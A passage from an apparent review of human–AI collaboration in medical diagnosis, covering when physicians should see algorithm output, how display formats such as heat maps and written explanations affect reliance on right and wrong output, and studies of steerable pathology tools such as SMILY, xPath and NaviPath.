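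Displacement also adds a second physician's opinion in difficult cases, so its results don't isolate the effect of hiding the output. In *Process over Skill*, Cabitza (2026) tested nine protocols of this kind and concluded that a well-structured process can matter more than the participants' individual skill.

### Second and concurrent reading in radiology

In radiology, second and concurrent reading differ most consistently in how long they take. Gleeson and colleagues cite several studies in which radiologists who used software to look for lung nodules on CT scans were faster with concurrent reading and only minimally less accurate. The evidence is limited, though, and results vary. Many of these studies also tested a single task, whereas a radiologist reading a real chest CT has to examine the rest of the chest too.

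An algorithm doesn't necessarily save time even when its output is available from the start. Gleeson and colleagues report that an algorithm shortened reading time for normal screening mammograms but slightly lengthened it for abnormal ones. False alarms take time whether the reader or the algorithm judges first, and one of the veterinary radiologists complained that when a flag is wrong, "it's an extra step to 'ignore' it".

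Using an algorithm as a second reader may be worth the extra time when a missed finding is dangerous. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of bleeding inside the skull in which the algorithm performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested 231 emergency physicians in Turkey with 20 chest X-rays. Ten showed a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which was hard to see in five of them. The physicians first said whether they suspected a pneumothorax, then saw the same X-ray with the algorithm's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

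On the five difficult X-rays, physicians had answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. In 211 of these cases (62%), they ordered a CT after seeing the mark. On the ten X-rays without a pneumothorax, the share of physicians who intended to order a CT rose by only 5.7 percentage points.

These physicians were far more willing to act on the output than the veterinary radiologists, who changed about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. One reason may be that the physicians didn't have to retract anything. A physician who still doubts that there is a pneumothorax can order a CT to be safe, whereas a radiologist who changes a diagnosis has to admit that the first one was wrong.

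The experiment can't show how well second reading protects physicians against wrong output, because every mark was correct. It also had no group that saw the marks from the start. About 30% of the paired answers were logically inconsistent, as when a physician diagnosed a pneumothorax and then said that the algorithm had persuaded her to drop the CT, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

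### Interfaces that force people to think first

Second reading is a type of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Other types show the output only on request, or make the user wait for a deliberately slow algorithm.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong output when they had to answer before seeing it. The participants were lay people, and the study wasn't medical. Fogliato and colleagues, who found similar results with veterinary radiologists, point out that experts may behave differently because they have established ways of working and may be reluctant to use an algorithm's advice.

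Other experiments with lay people have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which answering first slightly improved predictions, and an earlier one of their own that found no difference in performance and no anchoring. They also note that cognitive forcing takes extra time and makes people less willing to work with the algorithm. The veterinary radiologists in the two-step group rated the algorithm's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group, although both groups took about the same time.

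Such ratings matter because physicians can often ignore software they dislike. If a radiologist clicks through the second reading in a few seconds, it adds to her work without giving the patient a real second opinion.

### Choosing an order

The case for showing the output from the start is strongest when the algorithm is more accurate than the physicians using it and time is short. Physicians will probably accept more of its correct output, as in the knee MRI and heart tracing experiments, and they may read CT scans faster. But they will also accept more of its incorrect output, so this order is harder to justify if nobody has tested the algorithm on the hospital's own patients.

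Asking the physician to judge first makes more sense when missing a finding would be dangerous and a further test can confirm it or rule it out, as with a suspected pneumothorax. It also makes more sense when the algorithm errs often or its error rate is unknown. Judging first added no measurable delay with the dog X-rays and about a minute and a half per case with the language model. The extra time is worthwhile only if physicians seriously reconsider when the output contradicts them, and reasons they can check may help more than a flag alone.

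Little evidence so far supports letting the algorithm go first while the physician only checks its result. The "AI-first" experiments didn't test this, because the physicians still examined each case and made their own diagnosis. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an algorithm read chest X-rays first and passed the cases it was unsure about to physicians. This was more accurate than the reverse order (86.9% compared with 82.4%). But that arrangement divides the cases between physician and algorithm, so it doesn't show whether physicians notice errors in output they only have to approve.

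Fogliato and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they did not test. Radiologists would see the output from the start, but if they disagreed with a confident result on a critical finding, they would have to write down their reasons or ask a second radiologist. This would take extra time only when either the radiologist or the algorithm is probably making a serious mistake. It would not help when the radiologist agrees with a wrong result, so a hospital might also ask radiologists to read a random sample of images before seeing the output, to find out how often that happens.

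## What should the physician be shown?

The physician has to decide whether the algorithm is right about her patient, and what she can check depends on the display. Developers can present the same result as a single word, a list of probabilities, a few pictures or a paragraph of reasons. Many add an explanation, a display meant to show why the algorithm reached its result, hoping it will help physicians notice when the algorithm is wrong. There is little evidence so far that explanations do this reliably.

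### One skin lesion, five displays

Suppose a woman shows her family doctor a brown mole that is slightly lopsided and darker along one edge. The doctor photographs it, and an algorithm classifies it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The mole is harmless, but a colleague had drawn a pen mark beside it, and the algorithm had learned from its training images to associate pen marks with melanoma.

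If the screen shows only the label "melanoma", the doctor can compare it with her own opinion, but she can't tell whether the algorithm nearly chose another diagnosis.

A list of probabilities might read melanoma 55%, atypical mole 35%, other 10%. The physician can see that a harmless mole came second and look for features that distinguish it from melanoma. But she can rely on the 55% only if the algorithm is calibrated for patients like hers. The percentages also add up to 100 even when the lesion is of a kind absent from the algorithm's training data. The list also gives her no reason to consider the pen.

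A physician shown similar past cases can judge the resemblance herself, and she may notice that all the retrieved moles have pen marks. How useful the cases are depends a lot on how the software selects them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested software that retrieved only images with the diagnosis the algorithm had predicted. Six melanomas that resemble the patient's mole look convincing, but the physician also needs to know how many harmless moles resemble it just as closely.

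A heat map colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the result. Here the colour would fall on the pen mark, and the doctor would have a good reason to ignore the output. If the colour fell on the mole, she would learn much less, because an algorithm can use the right part of the image and still classify it wrongly. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that some heat maps change substantially after small changes to the image, and others highlight broad regions instead of precise structures.

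A written explanation might say that the mole is asymmetric, with an irregular border and several shades of brown. The doctor can check each claim against the photograph, but all three can be partly true of a harmless mole. If a language model wrote the explanation after the algorithm made its prediction, the features it lists may not be the reasons for the prediction, and it won't mention a pen mark on the skin even if the mark influenced the algorithm.

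The choice of display can affect accuracy. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an article on examining skin lesions under magnification, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that an algorithm could help clinicians recognise skin cancer, but the benefit varied with the clinicians' experience and how the software presented its advice.

### Persuading is different from exposing errors

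A persuasive explanation makes the physician more likely to accept the output, right or wrong. An explanation that helps her detect errors makes her better at accepting the right output and rejecting the wrong. In this invented example, a physician makes yes-or-no decisions about 100 lesions, so rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer:

| | Right output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Correct decisions if the algorithm is 80% accurate | Correct decisions if it is 60% accurate |
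|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 65% | 75 | 65 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 75% | 30% | 74 | 73 |

With the better algorithm, the persuasive explanation is slightly more helpful, because most of the output it leads the physician to accept is right. With the worse algorithm, the explanation loses most of its benefit. Average accuracy with a good algorithm is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of explanation.

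Xu and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong output. They asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the algorithm, which was right about 10 of them and wrong about 2. Everyone saw one of four displays, and the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Display | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong | All photographs |
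|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the algorithm was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations had the highest average gain, but only because the algorithm was right five times out of six. If people reacted in the same way to an algorithm that was right less than about 61% of the time, written explanations would lower their accuracy. The differences between the average gains could be due to chance. But when the algorithm was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone, and that difference was statistically significant.

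The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. It rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to judge. When the algorithm mistook an atypical but harmless mole for melanoma, for example, the explanation included the fact that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a standard warning sign. Lay people couldn't know how little it meant in this case. They tended to trust written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

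### Heat maps and a biased algorithm

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that an algorithm is using the wrong evidence. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes their experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read real cases of respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time.

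The researchers showed the clinicians two kinds of algorithm, one that made reasonably accurate predictions and one that was deliberately biased, for example by giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

The reasonably accurate algorithm raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased algorithm lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not help clinicians recover from this drop, even though the maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

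To benefit from such a heat map, a physician has to notice that the colour lies on the bones, realise that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the algorithm is estimating the patient's age instead of diagnosing a disease. She then has to reject a diagnosis that may look reasonable for a patient of 85. A physician who can't make these connections will probably take the coloured image as a sign that the software has examined the X-ray carefully.

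The evidence of bias was on the screen in this experiment, so the result is a problem for any safeguard that relies on physicians being able to inspect an algorithm's reasoning, as the FDA's exemption for decision support software does.

Heat maps may not add much to a sound algorithm either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the algorithm's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

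Other experiments have found clearer benefits from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% for those who saw only the algorithm's output and 83.8% for those who also saw an explanation (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the explanations seem to have helped by reducing false alarms.

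Some positive results don't show whether explanations help people notice the algorithm's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the algorithm's advice was correct, so any explanation that made people follow the advice would have improved their scores.

### Do physicians do best with the prediction alone?

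Xu and colleagues also showed the same four displays to 153 primary care physicians, who had the much harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph alone. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, makes two claims that need qualification. It reports that clinicians performed best with only the algorithm's prediction and that the algorithm's mistakes did not mislead them.

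The prediction, which came with a confidence level, raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by about 26 percentage points. The written explanation raised it by about 18, the smallest gain of the four displays. But the study had fewer than 40 physicians per display, too few to reliably detect a difference of 8 points, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the written explanation to 4 points better. So explanations didn't clearly help the physicians, but it's uncertain whether they made them less accurate.

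Physicians may have followed wrong output even though it hardly changed their accuracy. The claim that they resisted it is based on that finding, but their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without help, so they had few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the algorithm would have followed bad advice without changing her score. The lay people started at about 70% accuracy and could lose far more.

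Xu and colleagues addressed the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the algorithm was right. This supports the idea that expertise offers some protection. The measure has a weakness, though, because someone who knows little about skin disease will usually miss the few cases that the algorithm gets wrong, whether or not she follows its advice. For the same reason, the definition partly guarantees the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the output.

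The larger problem for the physicians may have been relying on the algorithm too little. The researchers chose the photographs so that the algorithm would be right about 79% of the time, yet the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 33% of cases after they saw its output. At least one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases. They often seem to have added the algorithm's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

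Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, as they made confidence a better guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the algorithm. The benefit persisted when the algorithm was wrong, while the other displays made confidence a worse guide. In a clinic, this could matter more than a small change in accuracy, because a doctor who is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Timing may matter too, since showing the written explanation before physicians gave their own answer raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points.

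An algorithm can mislead even specialists without giving an elaborate explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, an algorithm raised the accuracy of 12 dermatologists at distinguishing melanomas from moles from 65.0% to 73.6%. But when they had been right and the algorithm was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. The harm is easier to see in these dermatologists than in the primary care physicians because the dermatologists started with more correct answers.

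### Misleading explanations for medical students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested the effect of explanations designed to mislead. They randomly divided 111 medical students into three equal groups. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group received no explanations, another received correct ones and the third received misleading ones.

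EndoAI (2026), a news service, reports that all the explanations had a similar length and format, and that the misleading ones often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion. The students therefore couldn't recognise a misleading explanation by its style, and checking its facts often wasn't enough, because they also had to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from them.

Teng and colleagues found that misleading explanations significantly reduced students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students shown misleading explanations were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

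The students had not yet begun their main clinical training and found the questions extremely hard. The group without explanations scored 21%, about what they would get by guessing on five-option questions. Inexperience could easily explain why students accepted false arguments, but it should have led them to accept correct arguments too, which would have raised their scores. Until someone explains why that didn't happen, the trial is better evidence that beginners can be misled than that correct explanations are useless, and it is weak evidence about practising physicians.

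### Explanations that a physician can test

Developers can build an algorithm whose explanation is the actual basis for its diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes one that looks for characteristics dermatologists associate with melanoma and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The screen lists the characteristics the algorithm detected and outlines where they appear.

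Suppose the algorithm reports two characteristics in the family doctor's photograph, and she sees that one of them is a hair lying across the mole. Only one characteristic is left, so the diagnosis no longer follows from the algorithm's rule. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V explained a prediction that a separate model had made, so refuting one of GPT-4V's reasons would not have shown that the prediction was wrong.

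In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the algorithm's output alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If the algorithm was usually right, the average gain could also have come partly from explanations persuading dermatologists to agree with it.

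Many studies measure trust instead of errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. More trust is an improvement only if physicians had trusted the algorithm too little. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, explaining the advice with annotations on the X-rays changed physicians' average confidence by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

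Physicians may also trust an algorithm more because its explanation matches their own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the algorithm's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its reasons matched theirs (a correlation of 0.087). The correlation disappeared when the researchers hid the explanations. Matching reasons may only mean that the clinician and the algorithm relied on the same features, so a familiar explanation could encourage correlation neglect, where the clinician treats the algorithm's agreement as independent evidence.

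Different explanations can also expose different errors. A local explanation covers the patient on the screen, while a global one describes how the algorithm generally reaches its results. A physician may need both, as *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* illustrates for cancer staging (working out how far a tumour has spread). One display let radiologists verify individual lesions and spot a false one, but not check how the algorithm turned those lesions into a stage. A more abstract display lowered their confidence when it revealed errors in that logic, but they found it hard to interpret. They most trusted the display that resembled their own clinical reasoning, though it also took more mental effort. These findings come from interviews, so they don't establish which display would prevent the most mistakes.

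### Showing doubt or withholding a result

Software can also warn the physician when its output is doubtful. The simplest warning is a probability, as in the family doctor's list, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing the algorithm's confidence.

One reason may be that physicians don't know how much to trust the software. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested a step meant to match physicians' trust to the reliability of a program that lists possible diagnoses. The step did not improve their diagnostic accuracy, and physicians who went through it still overestimated the program's accuracy by about 30%. The researchers suggest that the step may have failed because physicians got no warning when they trusted the program too much.

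Highlighting doubtful areas can even increase physicians' trust, although a pure warning should lower it in doubtful cases. The systematic review on trust describes a survey of pathologists by Evans and colleagues. The software highlighted the areas that determined whether it made a prediction with high or low confidence, and 70% of the pathologists said that these explanations increased their trust.

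Another possibility is to show nothing when the algorithm is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that output in the middle of the probability range did harm, which gives this idea some indirect support.

Suppose an algorithm classifies 1,000 lesions. It has high confidence in 800 of its results, and 95% of those are right. It has low confidence in the other 200, and only 60% of those are right. If the software shows every result, the physician sees 120 wrong ones. If it withholds the low-confidence results, she sees 40. But those 40 are high-confidence errors, and she may be less alert to them after seeing so many correct results.

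She also has to judge the 200 doubtful lesions alone, and these may well be difficult for her too. Suppose she would get 70% of them right without the output. Withholding it would then lead to 8 more correct decisions if she would get 66% right with it, but 10 fewer if she would get 75% right with it. A hospital can find out which is true only by comparing its physicians' decisions on such lesions with and without the output.

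Showing no result can also mislead doctors. Missing marks seem to have misled readers in the mammography experiment with eye tracking, and a doctor who sees no warning beside a mole may likewise assume that the algorithm found nothing wrong. Software that withholds a doubtful result should therefore display a clear notice that it has done so, worded so that doctors don't mistake it for an all-clear.

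## Can physicians steer an algorithm that misjudges what matters?

A heat map may show the family doctor that the algorithm reacted to a pen mark, but she can only reject the output. Some software lets physicians tell the algorithm which features matter and run it again. In small experiments, pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, have liked such tools. It's still unclear whether the tools make their diagnoses more accurate.

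*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, an image-search prototype from Google. A pathologist submits a picture of a patient's tissue, and SMILY returns the most similar pictures from past patients, with their diagnoses. She can use them to check what else the tissue might be, as she might otherwise use a textbook.

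Whether two tissue samples are similar depends on what the pathologist wants to know. Two samples of prostate tissue can look alike because both contain a lot of connective tissue, or because the glands in both have fused. Fusion helps to distinguish a grade 3 cancer from a more serious grade 4, while the connective tissue may be irrelevant. What matters can also change during a single case. One pathologist told Cai and colleagues that inflammation might interest her at one moment and be a distraction the next. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still have no information about which question she is asking.

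### How SMILY searches for similar images

A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that serve as coordinates. Similar images usually have coordinates that are close together. SMILY compares the coordinates of the pathologist's image, called the query, with those of the stored images and displays the closest matches, about 15 per page. Cai and colleagues added three tools that change where the search starts without changing the network.

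The pathologist uses the cropping tool to select part of her image, such as one gland. The network processes the selection as a new image with its own coordinates, and SMILY searches among stored images of a similar size.

She can also choose examples from the results. SMILY averages their embeddings and searches around the average, ignoring the original query.

Sliders let her ask for more or less of a concept, such as fused glands. To build them, two pathologists marked which concepts were present in 100 images. For each concept, a linear classifier then found the flat boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with the concept from those without it. The concept's direction, V, is at right angles to this boundary. If the pathologist moves the slider to +0.5, the query q becomes

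**q + 0.5V**

and SMILY looks for the images closest to this new point. About 20 labelled images were enough to find almost the same direction as the full set.

In an invented example, each image has two coordinates instead of 128. The first rises with the amount of connective tissue and the second with the fusion of the glands. (In a real embedding, single coordinates rarely have such a clear meaning.) The second coordinate is around 0 for images without fused glands and around 4 for images with them. The boundary is then a horizontal line at 2, and V points straight up, say V = (0, 4).

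The patient's image is at (4, 1), with a lot of connective tissue and little fusion. Moving the slider to +0.5 shifts the query to (4, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (4, 3). If the pathologist instead chooses past images C and D as examples, the query becomes their average, (2.5, 4). The last three columns give each image's distance from the query:

| Past image | Diagnosis | Coordinates | Original query | Slider at +0.5 | C and D as examples |
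|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grade 3 | (5, 1) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| B | Grade 3 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| C | Grade 4 | (4, 4) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| D | Grade 4 | (1, 4) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| E | Grade 4 | (2, 3) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The original search ranks A and B first, while the search with the slider ranks C and E first. The slider changes only the fusion. Using the average of C and D also lowers the amount of connective tissue relative to the patient's image, a change the pathologist didn't ask for. Real users had the same trouble with examples. One noticed that his searches weren't improving because all the images he chose contained a lot of connective tissue, and he fixed this with a slider.

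### Do the tools find the right images?

Cai and colleagues first tested whether the tools changed the results as intended. Two pathologists rated how strongly a feature was present in the results, on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which results came from a refined search:

| Tool | Searches | Rating without the tool | Rating with the tool | Searches in which the tool increased the feature |
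|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Choosing examples | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Sliders | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

The sliders worked best, though they sometimes brought in unrelated features. At its maximum, the slider for fused glands returned some harmless connective tissue whose small dots looked like heavily fused glands. When users moved it the other way, they expected separate glands but sometimes got images with no glands. Cai and colleagues fixed this by training the classifier to distinguish fused glands from separate ones, instead of from everything else.

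This test shows that pathologists can control what SMILY retrieves, but not whether that control helps them diagnose cancer. Cai and colleagues examined that question with 12 pathologists.

### Higher trust without a measured gain in accuracy

Each pathologist judged six images of prostate tissue, three with SMILY and three with a conventional interface that listed similar images in order and offered no way to refine the search. Cai and colleagues chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed. Some were on the border between two grades, some contained a large but irrelevant feature, and others had a mixture of patterns. The pathologists gave these average ratings, again from 1 to 7:

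| | SMILY | Conventional interface |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Benevolence of the system | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

Capability and benevolence come from a standard way of measuring trust. All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally", and they looked through fewer pages of results when using it. But Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or in the pathologists' confidence (p = 0.7).

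The study produced 72 diagnoses, 36 with each interface, which is too few to show that accuracy stayed the same. If each diagnosis was either right or wrong, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues say that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial. Accuracy is also hard to measure on images that experts have disagreed about, because the reference standard may be wrong.

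The comparison also favoured SMILY because, besides the three refinement tools, it let pathologists filter the results by diagnosis, see different variants of a disease and view a chart of how close each result was to the query. Users of the conventional interface could only page through the results. A simple list with a diagnosis filter might have received much better ratings, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from cropping, examples or sliders.

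If being able to adjust the algorithm makes pathologists trust it more but doesn't improve their diagnoses, it may also make them more willing to follow the algorithm's mistakes. Cai and colleagues mention the risk that users will believe results are improving when they aren't, and cite research on settings that work as placebos.

### How pathologists tested the algorithm

The pathologists also used the tools to find out why SMILY had returned a surprising image, a use Cai and colleagues hadn't designed them for. One pathologist kept seeing images of a precancerous change called PIN and began to doubt his own reading. Either SMILY was reacting to something irrelevant, or he had overlooked something important.

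Pathologists cropped out the feature they suspected and searched again to see whether the results changed. Suppose a pathologist thinks the search returned images of PIN because of a second gland in the corner of her image. If the PIN images disappear when she crops out that gland, she can examine it to decide whether it really is precancerous. If they remain, something else in her image is responsible, perhaps something she missed.

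This is more informative than a heat map in one respect, because she changes the image and sees what happens. But cropping can remove several features at once, and even a successful test only identifies what the search depended on. She still needs her own knowledge of pathology to decide whether the algorithm was right to depend on it.

The tools also encouraged different ways of thinking. Choosing examples was intuitive but slow, at a median of 86 seconds per attempt, because users had to pick good images and then work out whether the results had improved. Sliders took 15 seconds and made users think about which features mattered. One user said the list of sliders reminded him of features he hadn't considered. Some used the slider for fused glands to view images ranging from separate to fused glands, each with its diagnosis, and judged where their own case belonged.

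### When the results repeat the physician's own opinion

Some pathologists treated the refined results as evidence for a diagnosis. They felt reassured when each refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they suspected.

The invented example shows why this can be a mistake. When the pathologist chooses C and D, both grade 4, the three closest images are E, C and D, all grade 4. She might take this as confirmation, but SMILY no longer uses the patient's image once she has chosen examples, so she would get the same results for any patient.

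A slider keeps the patient's image in the search but adds a feature that the image may not have. Moving the slider from zero to +0.5 changes the two closest images from grade 3 to grade 4, although the patient's tissue hasn't changed. This helps physicians learn what a more fused sample would mean, but it gives little evidence of how fused this sample is. One participant worried about this and asked how much of the result just reflected his own interpretation.

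Cai and colleagues recognise the danger of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that software could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or alert her when a refinement adds evidence for a diagnosis she isn't considering. Showing the original results beside the refined ones might also help.

Physicians can also steer language models by mentioning what they suspect, as Everett and colleagues found with GPT-4. A physician who is right can steer the model away from an error, but one who is wrong can lead it to make the same mistake she did. The title of a paper by Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describes both effects: *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*.

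### What pathologists want to know before they start

A pathologist who knows an algorithm's usual mistakes has less need to discover them by experiment. Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an algorithm's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular result, the pathologists wanted to know the algorithm's general strengths and weaknesses, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to do well. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. If a colleague tends to grade cancers severely, for example, a pathologist can allow for that.

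In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) turned these requests into training materials for a study in which 20 pathologists graded prostate biopsies with and without an algorithm. The materials described the algorithm's training data, the experts who had labelled those data, and the information the algorithm lacked. They also warned that the algorithm could make mistakes no human would make. For instance, it could label half of a single gland as cancer and the other half as healthy, because it had learned visual patterns and not biology.

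Standard performance figures were of little use to the pathologists, who didn't know how their own accuracy compared. They wanted to know what to do when they leaned towards one grade and the algorithm gave another. The developers compared the algorithm with general pathologists and found that it was especially good at distinguishing the two lowest grade groups, where pathologists tended to choose the higher one. They therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between groups 1 and 2 to consider the algorithm's answer carefully if it was group 1.

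This advice concerns a specific disagreement, so it is more useful than an overall accuracy figure. Participants called it the most valuable part of the training, but only 9 of the 17 who gave feedback mentioned it afterwards. Those nine graded 78% of cases correctly with the algorithm and 71% without it. The other eight graded 72% correctly with the algorithm and 69% without it.

The advice may have caused the larger gain, but the evidence is weak. Cai, Winter and colleagues made the comparison after the study and caution that it can't establish causation. People who remember instructions may also pay more attention to the algorithm in general. Everyone received the training, so there was no control group. Even so, an on-screen reminder when this disagreement occurs would be easy to test and wouldn't depend on memory.

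The developers also adjusted the algorithm to miss fewer tumours, in response to the pathologists' requests. The pathologists were much more worried about missed tumours than about false alarms, because they could catch a false alarm themselves but might never look at an area that the algorithm had left unmarked. Such requests are another way for physicians to influence an algorithm's priorities, though an individual pathologist can't use them to adjust the algorithm for a particular patient.

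### Correcting one finding at a time

xPath, a program for grading meningiomas (a common type of brain tumour), lets pathologists correct the findings that lead to a diagnosis. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *xPath*, designed it to follow the World Health Organization's grading rules. Under these rules, 4 to 19 dividing cells in ten neighbouring fields of view make a tumour grade II, and 20 or more make it grade III. Other features can also raise the grade.

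Suppose xPath finds 21 dividing cells and suggests grade III. The pathologist clicks through them and rejects three, which she recognises as white blood cells. The count falls to 18, and if nothing else supports grade III, xPath changes its suggestion to grade II. She can also add dividing cells that xPath missed. One participant found five in addition to the 19 on xPath's list and raised the tumour to grade III.

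Twelve medical professionals graded small test cases. They were right in 17 of 20 cases with xPath and in 7 of 12 with an ordinary image viewer. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12). Everyone graded one case with the viewer and between one and four with xPath. More able participants graded more of the xPath cases, which could make the program look better than it is.

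All three errors with xPath came from over-reliance. The participants spent most of their time checking what the algorithm had found, and overlooked features it had missed. One admitted that he "got caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgot to examine the whole case. The buttons for accepting and rejecting findings can't prevent such errors, because they only apply to findings already on the list.

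Correcting the algorithm also took time. Participants spent an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds on each case with xPath, 77 seconds longer than with the viewer, though they rated xPath as taking much less effort. Some said they would have looked beyond the suggested areas with more time.

### Sliders that pathologists set once

The same research group gave pathologists sliders in NaviPath, a program that guides them to the parts of a tissue scan most likely to contain dividing cells. Finding these cells by hand is slow because they are tiny and rare. Three sliders let a pathologist set how much weight the program gives to cell density, the estimated chance of cell division in an area, and the number of dividing cells already detected. A fourth controls how readily the algorithm flags a cell.

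Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, tested it with 15 pathologists, 13 of them still in training, on scans of breast tumours from dogs:

| | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with NaviPath | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells found (sensitivity) | 18% | 61% | 51% |
| Reported cells that were really dividing | 40% | 78% | 64% |

The pathologists did much better with NaviPath than without it. With NaviPath, they also did better on average than the algorithm alone, which would be complementarity, but that difference could be due to chance. Gu, Wang and colleagues scored the algorithm only on the areas that each pathologist had visited with NaviPath, so even the last column depends partly on the pathologists' choices.

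Steering probably contributed little to these gains. Participants usually set the sliders at the start and then left them alone. Moving a slider sometimes changed nothing, and one participant pointed out that adjusting the settings would be a lot of work for someone with hundreds of slides to examine. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the program's suggestions about where to look. The areas that pathologists visited with NaviPath contained about seven times as many dividing cells as those they found by themselves.

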